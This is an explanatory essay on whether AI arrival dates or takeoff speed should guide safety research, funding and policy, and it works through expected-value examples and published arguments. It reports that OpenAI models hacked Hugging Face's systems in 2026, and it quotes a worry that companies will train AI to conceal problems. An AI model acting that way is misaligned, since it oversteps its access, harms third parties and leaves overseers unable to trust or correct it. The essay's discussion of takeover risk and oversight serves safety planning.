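Trevor Levin, who later wrote *Timelines to what?*, commented under Elmore's post as tlevin. He agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but strongly disagreed that they already knew what they needed to know. He listed five questions that would be easier to answer with more precise predictions of when the most important decisions about transformative AI will come.

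The first was how far the current US administration, or people under its authority, will make those decisions. Another commenter, OscarD, applied this to someone who wants to specialise in influencing one party. He argued that the more likely they think transformative AI is to arrive by January 2029, the more they should favour the Republicans. He gave the Democrats about a 50% chance of holding the presidency after that. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo discusses a president who must decide in 2028 or 2029 whether to make a deal with China to slow AI down. A new presidential term begins in January 2029, so a one-year difference could change who makes that decision.

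Levin also asked whether the people making the decisions will remember what anyone said in 2025. If they will, public communication is worth more compared with research or training. A third question was whether the decisions will come soon enough that someone who goes to graduate school loses more by being away than they gain in expertise. A fourth was when philanthropists should spend, since several arguments for waiting are much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away. Finally, Levin asked how similar the most transformative models will be to present ones, which affects the value of technical safety research on present models.

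The answers to most of these questions would not change Brundage's list. A political campaigner who learns that the next president will make the important decisions still campaigns for regulation, but talks to different people. A philanthropist who learns that those decisions are ten years away may fund the same organisations more slowly. Levin's question about future models could have a larger effect, because a researcher who expects AGI to be built very differently from today's systems might switch to another line of research. Elmore replied to Levin about how to persuade the public and elites, but did not address his five questions. She told another commenter that people know the future too coarsely to base important moves on what kinds of AI will exist. That is a reason to doubt that anyone can answer Levin's last question, but the answer would still matter.

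David Manheim defended the decision claim in policy, where he had seen timelines get more attention than they needed. He wrote that if society faces 90% unemployment or a threat to its existence, the difference between 5 and 7 years doesn't matter because the policies it needs are identical, though he added that there would be important political differences. He was writing in April 2025, so 5 and 7 years lead to 2030 and 2032, which fall within the same US presidential term but different Congresses. Three and five years would have fallen on either side of an inauguration. Manheim and Levin can therefore both be right, because the choice of politicians to approach depends on the date even if the text of a good law does not.

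### Does asking early for a pause use up political capital?

Elmore's claim that a pause is worth seeking at any date depends partly on a disputed question about politics. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued that a pause is most valuable when AI is automating its own improvement and becoming powerful enough to threaten a takeover. At that stage, having two years instead of two months for certain safety tasks could make an enormous difference. He also expected more political momentum by then, because there would be clearer evidence of what AI could do. An earlier pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the opportunity for a later one.

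He also objected that if only the most worried companies pause early, the least worried gain influence over what happens next, and the same is true of countries. A pause would be far down his list of requests to policymakers, because it would take a lot of political capital for the benefit it brings. He would rather ask for intense work on alignment and for governments to gain the ability to supervise AI companies. He thought he might view a pause differently if all the great powers backed a binding international agreement.

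David Kristoffersson put Shulman's argument to Elmore in May 2025. She answered that trying to time a pause was overly clever. She thought alarming incidents would help the cause mainly if people had already heard that a pause could prevent them, and that PauseAI would gain political capital through time and conversation rather than use it up.

Will Aldred replied to Kristoffersson by quoting a 2022 passage from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger cited research finding that when US presidents got legislation passed, this led to further legislative success instead of using up their influence. People who see someone change things come to regard that person as influential. Aldred inferred that winning a pause now would make later pauses more likely, and he considered this a major reason he disagreed with Shulman.

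A commenter called GideonF argued instead that an early pause was very unlikely unless AI became a much more prominent political issue, and that if it did, it would probably do so near the critical point Shulman had in mind. Campaigners today would mostly be preparing an idea for use then.

The evidence about presidents concerns winning, and a campaign that asks for a pause for years without getting one has not won anything. If the finding applies to campaign groups at all, it favours starting with demands that are likely to succeed, perhaps including the reporting requirements that Shulman welcomed. Elmore and GideonF defend asking for a pause, which could spread the idea even while governments refuse. Neither defence answers Shulman's worry about losing ground to less cautious developers, since that would happen after a pause began, however campaigners had won it.

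If asking for a pause builds support, campaigners should ask now on any timeline. If the world is likely to get only one pause, they need to know when it would do the most good, though they may not need to forecast the year. Shulman would wait until AI reached a certain stage of development, and campaigners could watch for signs that AI was automating AI research without having predicted when that would start. But they would still need some idea of the date to have a movement ready by then. Another commenter, calebp, thought a pause campaign's organizers would also need timelines to judge how fast to use its money and people, and whether alarming incidents would come before society had lost control.

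### What the date leaves open

One commenter replying to Brundage agreed that the value of his broad goals hardly depends on timelines, but argued that the value of the specific actions people take to reach them does. The commenter reported saying about once a week, in conversations about careers or community building, that it all depended on AI timelines. In the commenter's view, early dates favoured outreach to promising technical safety researchers, somewhat later dates gave policy more weight, and distant dates favoured broader work on humanity's long-term future.

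One of the two trustees expects AI to do all the work of AI research by 2035, and the other expects this by 2045. They could test the argument on an item from Brundage's list, getting competent people into government. Both would fund it, but the first might pay for officials with ten years' experience to learn about AI, while the second would have time to support students who will become officials later.

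Brundage's argument is enough to put this programme on the foundation's agenda without a debate about timelines. It is a much weaker guide to the budget, the order of the work or the people to hire, which take up most of a funder's time once the general aim is agreed. It is also weaker for technical research. The researcher who replied to Brundage would do a different kind of work with 5, 10 or 20 years left, and Brundage's list covers all three with a single entry, "basic safety and policy research".

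## Lead times: when an arrival date begins to matter

A project that takes five years to produce anything is a poor choice if AI will make it useless in three. Wentworth accepted this in August 2022 but still concluded that timelines are mostly irrelevant to alignment research, because he thought the lead times were short. He estimated that a team would need about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at the time. A brilliant young recruit might need three to five years of study before making important progress.

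Each lead time sets a threshold. If AGI is more than about 18 months away, researchers needn't deploy today's best idea yet and should look for a better one, through theory or experiments. If it is more than about five years away, the field should invest heavily in recruiting and mentoring. If it is closer, it may be better to hire an experienced person who can contribute immediately, even one with little room to improve. Wentworth agreed that humanity's chances of survival may differ a lot depending on whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away. But all three are beyond both thresholds, so he thought researchers should do mostly the same work now in each case.

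The 18-month figure is a rule of thumb from software engineering. Wentworth argued that when a competent team takes longer than that, it has run into an unsolved research problem. He meant the figure as an upper bound and thought the true one was probably under six months. When a commenter called sudo asked whether he would care about timelines if deployment took five years, he said he would probably care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. So whatever the exact numbers, the arrival date matters when there is a real chance that AGI will arrive within the lead time of an action one might take.

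Wentworth reasoned in the same way about buying up AI chips or the companies that make them, which another commenter had suggested as a strategy that depends on timelines. He argued that chipmakers would raise prices within months and increase production within about two years, and that new companies would replace the purchased ones in about five. He therefore expected that nobody would seriously consider buying the companies unless AGI was about five years away. The arrival date matters for these purchases because their benefit is temporary, whereas it matters for a training programme because the benefit takes time to appear.

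### Research that pays late

In Wentworth's argument, alignment researchers either develop better ideas or deploy the best one they have. Sudo objected that many ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Working out what makes something an agent could be very valuable, but probably only after years of effort. Better methods of confining a dangerous AI might gain only a few weeks, but they could be ready soon. Both projects count as developing better ideas, but a researcher might still choose between them based on when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

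Wentworth called this a crux and mostly disagreed. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from problems that block many approaches at once, so solving any of them helps with something immediately. His research on abstraction began with questions about the nature of agents, but he thought it might also help build tools for inspecting today's AI models. If he is right, few worthwhile research projects take years to produce anything useful. He and sudo each offered examples, but these aren't enough to show how common such projects are.

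Another commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that it becomes too late to do some kinds of work long before AGI arrives. Scientists tend to contribute early in the development of a new technology, and engineers later. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers began testing aircraft. He thought that if AGI was less than 10 years away, most of the key theory behind it already existed, and it was probably unwise to start a research career that would produce nothing for five years. If AGI was less than five years away, he suggested becoming more of a research engineer. His 10-year threshold is twice as long as the longer of Wentworth's.

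*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* appeared within weeks. Its author mostly accepted Wentworth's premises, including both thresholds, but rejected his conclusion because AGI might arrive within them. The author expected current trends to lead to AGI in 10 years, give or take 5. The post also gave about a 5% chance that some group would find, within five years, a design that could rapidly improve itself without a large new investment in computing power, and perhaps a 10% chance that this would happen in the five years after that.

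The post argued that mentoring and research that needs many consecutive years of work had lower expected value because there might be as little as five years left. It recommended building a secure facility for testing potentially dangerous systems, since the field would need one eventually and building it early would not be a waste. This is close to a robust action, though the post argued that it was urgent based on a probability of early arrival.

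### The thresholds in late 2026

In 2022, Wentworth said that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff would not begin within 18 months. That was no longer true by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and all of 2027 falls within 18 months of their forecast, a period that ends in May 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a different milestone from AGI, but such a system could do the research that drives a takeoff.

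By Wentworth's own rule, anyone who accepts this forecast should be applying the best available alignment methods and choosing experienced recruits over novices. The forecasters' estimate fell below his shorter threshold quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, was still more than two years away.

Under this rule, an early date can matter even if it is unlikely. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is still far too high to ignore when choosing work with an 18-month lead time. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is enough to make the early date relevant to a training programme.

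Someone persuaded by Ramez Naam could expect AGI to arrive later than the shorter threshold. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the best-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. A researcher who agrees with him has more reason to keep looking for better ideas, while one who agrees with Lifland has reason to stop looking and deploy the ideas they have. Researchers need to take a position on this disagreement before choosing a project, but they don't need to know whether AGI, if it doesn't come soon, would come in 2040 or 2060.

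It can also be hard to know when one has crossed a threshold. Commenting on Wentworth's post, ryan_b doubted that anyone would switch to deployment merely because they had predicted AGI in five years and three and a half years had passed. He found it more plausible that someone would name the developments behind the prediction and switch after seeing them happen.

### Counting the benefit year by year

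A threshold tells a planner when the date could matter, but not whether it reverses the choice. A 5% chance of AGI arriving before a mentoring programme finishes takes about 5% off the programme's expected value. The programme would still be the best choice unless some alternative was already nearly as good. To compare projects properly, one can count each year's benefit separately and reduce it by the chance that AI will have arrived by then:

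Value of a project = Σₜ bₜ · S(t)

Here bₜ is the benefit the project would produce in year t, and S(t) is the probability that AI has not arrived by the end of that year. The formula gives no weight to benefits after AI arrives. If AI has the same chance p of arriving each year until it does, then S(t) = (1 − p)ᵗ.

Two hypothetical projects each run for eight years. Project A produces 1 unit of good each year. Project B produces nothing for three years, then 3 units a year. If AI never arrived, A would produce 8 units and B 15.

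| Yearly chance of arrival | Median wait | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3 years | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 20.6% | 3.0 years | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 27% | 2.2 years | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 2.2 | 2.0 |

B is the better choice until the yearly chance reaches about 27%, which corresponds to a median of about 2.2 years. With a median of three years, there is an even chance that AI arrives before B's first productive year, yet B still comes out ahead, 4.0 to 3.2. A project can therefore be worth choosing even when the median is shorter than its lead time. As with the foundation's break-even probability, a new forecast changes the choice only if it moves the median across the threshold, so a move from 20 years to 5 is no reason to leave B.

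The crossing point depends heavily on B's yearly payoff. If B produced 2 units a year instead of 3, A would overtake it at a yearly chance of about 12%, or a median of 5.3 years. A planner whose median is four years would therefore need to know whether B's payoff was nearer 2 or 3 units a year.

The commenters' objections also change the payoffs. If Wentworth is right that good foundational research helps along the way, B might produce half a unit a year during its first three years. B would then be worth more than A even at a 30% yearly chance of arrival, 2.8 units to 2.2. If jacob_cannell is right that theory has to come early, engineers might need another two years to apply each of B's results. At a 15% yearly chance, that would cut B's value from 5.8 to 4.2, almost level with A.

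A median also omits information that the formula uses. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year. Another thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 70% or 5%, depending on whether today's methods are enough. Both give AI about a 50% chance of arriving within two years. The first should choose A (with a value of 2.2, against 2.0 for B), but the second should choose B (with a value of 5.5, against 3.4 for A). Nearly all of B's value comes from the possibility that AI is slow to arrive, to which the second person gives a 50% chance.

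Funders can apply the same reasoning to money, since investing a dollar delays its benefit. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the best spending schedule and tentatively concludes that funders collectively should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases the best schedule was 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest, which is a modest gain but would be a lot of money for a large foundation.

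### Ord's case for keeping long projects

Ord wrote *Broad Timelines* in March 2026 for people who, like the second person above, can't rule out either early or late arrival. He argues that everyone should have a wide distribution because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. As Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution, AI that matches top human experts has a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. A plan that assumed arrival during the next term, the most likely of these periods, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

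His main example is whether to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. For some time he thought it was too late. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and reach readers. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He considers that reduction small, though he would regret the wasted effort if transformative AI did arrive in that time.

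The 80% is slightly too high, because a book continues to have effects after its fifth year and AI could cut those short. If its benefits were spread evenly over years 5 to 10, and Ord's probability of transformative AI rose steadily from 20% at five years to 50% at twelve, the book would keep about 70% of its value. This hardly weakens his argument, since a person's best option is often several times better than their next best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

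He lists other slow projects that people in AI safety may be undervaluing, including founding organisations and research fields, completing a PhD and rising to a senior position in government. In one of his examples, he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and it now has more than 10,000 members. In another, Allan Dafoe was trying to establish AI governance as a field when the two first met about ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show how much a slow project can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about what to start in 2026, because everyone who began a slow project in 2009 had more than a decade without transformative AI in which to finish it.

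Ord also wants long-term plans to depend less on present conditions. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms further along, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular. He would therefore consider some plans that couldn't work yet and put less effort into those tailored to today's governments and companies, which could fail under changed conditions even if they were finished well before AI arrives.

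Ord advises governments, civil society and academics to insure against early arrival. He worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against it and begun to bet on it.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed with many of Ord's points but that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at maybe 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taking other experts' opinions into account widened his distribution a little and moved its median somewhat later, but he didn't think this made much difference.

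These probabilities alone don't justify his conclusion. A five-year project would keep half its value on his figures, compared with 80% on Ord's:

| Chance of AI within five years | Share of value a five-year project keeps | How many times better than an immediate project it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord, transformative AI) | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% (Greenblatt, automated AI research) | 50% | 2 |
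| 80% (invented) | 20% | 5 |

A project three times as good as the alternative would still be the better choice after applying either Greenblatt's discount or Ord's. Ord has said that even a 50% loss would be worth accepting for a project with ten times the impact. In the invented example, a yearly chance of 13% roughly matches Greenblatt's probabilities, and at that rate B beats A by 6.6 to 4.5.

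Greenblatt's case depends more on leverage, or how much good a given effort can do if AI arrives at a particular time. He thinks leverage is higher if AI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem now and it is easier to design something useful for a world that has changed little. He also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, so most kinds of work would have more risk to reduce, and he thinks people reason better about concrete, near-term problems.

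The formula can include leverage by giving more weight to the cases where AI arrives early. At a yearly chance of 13%, A overtakes B only if work counts for more than about 4.3 times as much when AI arrives within five years as when it arrives later. Greenblatt gave no figure for this ratio, so his argument is hard to check against a particular pair of projects. Even with identical timelines, a researcher who thought the ratio was 2 should stay with B, and one who thought it was 10 should switch to A.

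Two authors writing for Forethought tried to estimate one part of leverage, the value of preventing an AI takeover. They judged that a future without a takeover would be about 30% to 50% more valuable if full automation of AI research came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. The main reason was that a fast, early transition would be more likely to leave a few people in control of almost everything. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30% to 50% more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good. They thought experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly manage this, but doubted that funders could, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in so short a time. They also warned that they might have rated the 2027 future as more valuable if they had made the same estimates on another day.

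They also point out that resources for AI safety can grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. After eight more years at those rates, it would be about two to six times as large and have better ideas about how to use its people and money. Greenblatt's observation that few people are working on the problem now may be a reason to recruit more, if there is time for them to become useful.

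His final argument is that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes early. Project A has this advantage, since it produces something every year. But a planner who starts with A can't always move to B later without loss. At a 13% yearly chance, three years of A followed by a switch to B would be worth 4.4 units, less than the 6.6 from starting B immediately. The gap is partly due to the example stopping after eight years, but starting B immediately would still be better if both projects continued indefinitely.

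Another reader questioned whether preparing for early AI is as harmless as Greenblatt suggests. The reader thought Anthropic and others had used the possibility of early AI to justify building more capable systems. That would be harmful if AI would otherwise have come late, and perhaps more harmful if it made AI come sooner.

Some work aims to make the future better if humanity keeps control, for example by preventing a small group from seizing power. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that this work may have more leverage if AI arrives late. He was very uncertain, but didn't currently agree or think that such work should take up a large share of total effort. Forethought, however, tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on long timelines, such as 2045. Two people who assign the same probabilities to arrival dates could therefore reasonably prepare for dates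 almost twenty years apart if they work on different problems.

### Work that is unfinished when AI arrives

The formula assigns no value to an unfinished project. Nesov (2025) disputes this assumption in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that people could hand incomplete research to AI systems, which would finish it much faster. A theory of agency that needed another fifteen years of human work might then be worth starting even if AI could do that work in three.

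Under the same post, Charbel-Raphaël objected that short timelines still make such research less useful, perhaps by a factor of 10, and that the people doing it could be doing something else. Even a tenth of the usefulness might be enough to matter. Suppose an unfinished B had partial value that grew as the project went on, up to a tenth of the 15 units B would produce if AI never arrived. If the chance of AI arriving were 30% each year, B's value would rise from 2.0 to about 2.6, ahead of A's 2.2. A tenth of a very valuable project can be worth more than all of an ordinary one, though the same reasoning would also apply to many unfinished projects that nobody would choose to continue.

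Another reader of the post pointed out that AI would also speed up other research. If companies use AI mainly to make their systems more capable, alignment research could finish sooner than expected but still too late. The reader concluded that people who want to speed up long-term research would have to persuade the leaders of AI companies to pursue it. They would also need time after the handover. Two years with AI systems that can do alignment research and still follow human direction might be enough to complete a half-developed theory, but two weeks probably wouldn't be, whether that period began in 2027 or 2045.

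## Takeoff speed as the more important variable

Takeoff speed affects how long researchers can work with capable AI before it far surpasses them, and either trustee could have two years or two weeks. Some researchers think the trustees should spend more time on this uncertainty than on the ten-year gap between their timelines, because fast and slow takeoffs call for different work whenever they begin.

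### What researchers should do at each speed

In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* that takeoff speed determines many basic things about how people in the field should see their job. In a slow takeoff, as he uses the term, AI is already a very big deal before anyone builds AGI. In a fast takeoff, AGI arrives without that earlier period of powerful but less capable systems.

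If takeoff is fast, the systems people see before AGI will not be much more alarming than today's, so the danger of an AI takeover will never look much more obvious than it does now. People who aren't already worried will have little new reason to start. Shlegeris concludes that those who are already worried will do most of the alignment research. Their job will then be much like that of any other scientist who wants a technical problem solved and tries to solve it.

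If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems appear first in systems too weak to threaten anyone's survival. Companies want their products to work, so they assign many people to those problems. A researcher who starts now will have done only a small part of the total work, and does best by working out which parts the companies will neglect. That requires predicting how AI will develop, and also which problems will be obvious to whom, and when.

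Shlegeris had changed his mind about several proposed methods for this reason. In one, called debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. In another, current AI systems help people evaluate the answers of new ones. He had come to think that companies would obviously do the simple versions of both, but he was unsure whether they would push the methods to their limits. A trustee who expects a fast takeoff might therefore fund basic research on debate, while one who expects a slow takeoff might fund only the parts that companies are likely to skip. Whether the trustee's timeline estimate is 2035 or 2045 doesn't directly affect that choice.

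Some readers of the post doubted that a slow takeoff would help as much as this suggests. One argued that companies will train their systems to conceal problems, since customers complain only about the problems they notice, so the risk of a takeover may never become more obvious, whatever the takeoff speed. Another replied that people would notice slightly misaligned products, and that small AI catastrophes would make the larger danger clearer. A further objection was that industry's fixes may not carry over, since engineers could make a self-driving car safe with a thousand special-purpose patches and learn nothing useful about AGI.

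Time can also run out in a slow takeoff, because some of the necessary research has to happen in sequence. If that research takes eleven years and takeoff lasts ten, adding people won't get it done in time. The commenter who made this point therefore wanted people to keep working directly on the technical problem even if they were certain takeoff would be slow.

Some of what Shlegeris expected from a slow takeoff has happened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slower pace. But President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as a hoax. Companies are also doing safety research themselves, though it gets a small share of their resources. Mint's *AI's role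 in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety.

These events occur on the way to AGI and don't settle how fast AI will improve once it reaches human-level research ability. The world could have years of warnings from weaker systems and then a takeoff lasting weeks.

### Pushing for a slow takeoff while preparing for a fast one

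In an earlier analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised that people should generally push towards a slow takeoff when they have any chance to influence it, but aim today's safety research at a fast one.

They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to go well, partly because researchers would know for years what kind of AI they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society and might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Competitors would have time to catch up with the first developer, which might roughly preserve the existing balance of power. Having many competing AI systems might not be good overall, but they thought it would make the outcome depend less on a failure in any one system.

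The abundance of work in a slow takeoff is also the reason to aim research at a fast one, because an additional researcher achieves more when few others are working on the problem. Both pieces of advice can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every tenfold increase in safety research adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, and a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much research as a fast one.

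| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety research | 100 researcher-years | 10,000 researcher-years |
| Chance of a good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Gain from ten more researcher-years | 0.41 points | 0.004 points |

A funder who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at only 10% should still aim its ten researcher-years at that case, where they add an expected 0.041 percentage points, compared with 0.004 for a slow takeoff. But if the same funder could lower the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to 9%, it would add 0.2 points. The choice of research project depends on how much an extra researcher helps at each speed, while the value of changing the speed depends on how much better a slow takeoff goes overall than a fast one.

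Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against confusing these choices. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff would oppose AI modelled closely on the brain, because it would be hard to understand and control. But that opacity might also make such AI worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They think this might be a reason to prefer it. They also worry that publicising the power of self-improving AI as a warning could encourage someone to build it.

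The date has a limited effect on the example. If takeoff begins ten years later and the field produces 50 researcher-years in each extra year, the totals become 600 and 10,500. At a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, research aimed at a fast takeoff is still the better choice, at 0.007 points versus 0.004. But at a 3% chance, the extra decade would reverse the choice. The funder needs to know the date only if it already thinks a fast takeoff is very unlikely.

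The advice about research also assumes that a little more work helps in a fast takeoff. If anything less than 1,000 researcher-years would be useless in that case, ten more would achieve nothing. A commenter asked about such pessimism, and the reply was that it should change the balance only modestly, because the arguments about how difficult the problem is were not robust.

### When a slow takeoff looks like a long timeline

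Greenblatt, who told Ord that most people should focus on short timelines, has written in a short comment that takeoff speed is much more important than dates when arguing for AI risk. He makes an exception for very short timelines, because strategy could change if full automation of AI research within a few years became much more or less likely. That exception makes his two positions compatible. He said he still writes about dates because he finds the subject quick to write about, many people are interested in it, and his estimates bear on the very short timelines that he thinks matter.

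Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, also traces disagreement about AI risk to takeoff speed, though she calls the disagreement "still mostly about timelines" in her post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. Ten years ago, she writes, people argued about whether AGI was a century away or perhaps only 20 years away. Now even many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI within ten years. She suspects they expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world after that.

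To compare views, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months, while physical technology changes little, and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On what the field calls the slow view, AI must also automate the physical production of chips and machines, so the same change takes years. She thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and believe automated science might add half a percentage point to economic growth or merely prevent a slowdown.

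The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has defended a version of the sceptics' view. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, he argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have to wait for their cars to fail on real roads to learn from the failures, and the public may not want to be part of the test.

Greenblatt and Cotra can agree on all of this and still describe it differently, because takeoff speed determines the time between two milestones, and "timelines" can refer to the date of either one. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to reach human-level research ability in 2028 and take ten years to get far beyond it. This forecaster has short timelines and expects a slow takeoff if "timelines" refers to 2028, but has long timelines if it refers to 2038.

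Two people could agree on when AI will go far beyond human-level research ability and still need entirely different plans, because the date doesn't show how long AI will take to get there from human level. If AI reached human level in 2028 and went far beyond it in about 2038, safety researchers would have ten years to study systems about as capable as themselves. If it reached human level in late 2037 and went far beyond it within weeks, they would have only those weeks to study such systems, though they would also have had nine more years to prepare.

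Cotra shows why the gap between the dates matters so much to arguments about risk. If a country's six-month lead in AI gives it weapons centuries ahead of its rivals' weapons, it could probably impose its will on everyone else. If AI merely keeps economic growth at 2%, a six-month lead is worth little. The same applies to slowing AI down. An extra year or two is very valuable if people would use it to absorb a century of technological change before the next century's worth arrived. (The two variables may not be independent: Forethought thinks later arrival probably means a slower takeoff, while *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.)

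### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Whether takeoff will be fast depends largely on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure this. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. In their simplified model it happens if:

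Return to research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. They set the first term to 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been tripling every year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the score by about 0.065 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Roughly, 15% more research would make algorithms 15% more efficient, which would add another point and start the next round.

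Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over that period, the reported effect of AI on the productivity of Anthropic's staff went from roughly no gain to a fourfold gain, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. At 9%, one extra point leads to a little under 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point, with each further gain smaller until the effect dies out.

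The 9% gain per point is an average over all 16 points, and the authors think the effect has been growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the last 8 points would again be 9% per point.

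The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that figure in the formula would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would imply that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. If research effort had also grown tenfold, the threshold would return to 15%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

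An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples, because many researchers think AI agents are so far collecting only the low-hanging fruit. Computing power may be another limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and other work besides final training runs, so a million AI researchers might add little without enough computers for their experiments.

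Anthropic has published a more direct measure of how much of its research AI does, the R&D Automation Index, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

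The share of work that AI leads does not show how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller because AI doesn't work instantly, or larger because AI also helps people with tasks it doesn't lead. Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The plausible range of METR's November estimate includes both less and more than a doubling. Even a confirmed doubling would be far from compressing years of progress into weeks. It could be the start of a takeoff, or a single gain that slows as the easy improvements run out.

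GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) takes the possibility of a faster takeoff seriously. Its authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It argues that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. If those systems built better successors, years of progress might take months or less. The paper considers preliminary evidence that this could happen despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), it also accepts that these obstacles or a shortage of hardware could slow or prevent it.

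Because of this speed, they advise governments to act before an acceleration begins by placing auditors inside the leading companies, requiring reports on how much research AI is doing, and establishing powers to limit the rate of improvement or stop dangerous experiments. A legislature could write such rules during a ten-year takeoff, but probably not during a two-month one.

### Is takeoff speed too hard to forecast?

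Knowing that takeoff speed matters may not help the trustees much if nobody can predict it. Forecasters of dates can at least extend a trend in what AI can do, but forecasting takeoff speed means saying how research will go once AI does most of it, which nobody has seen happen. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence about the most important term in their formula, the effect of more capable AI on research effort.

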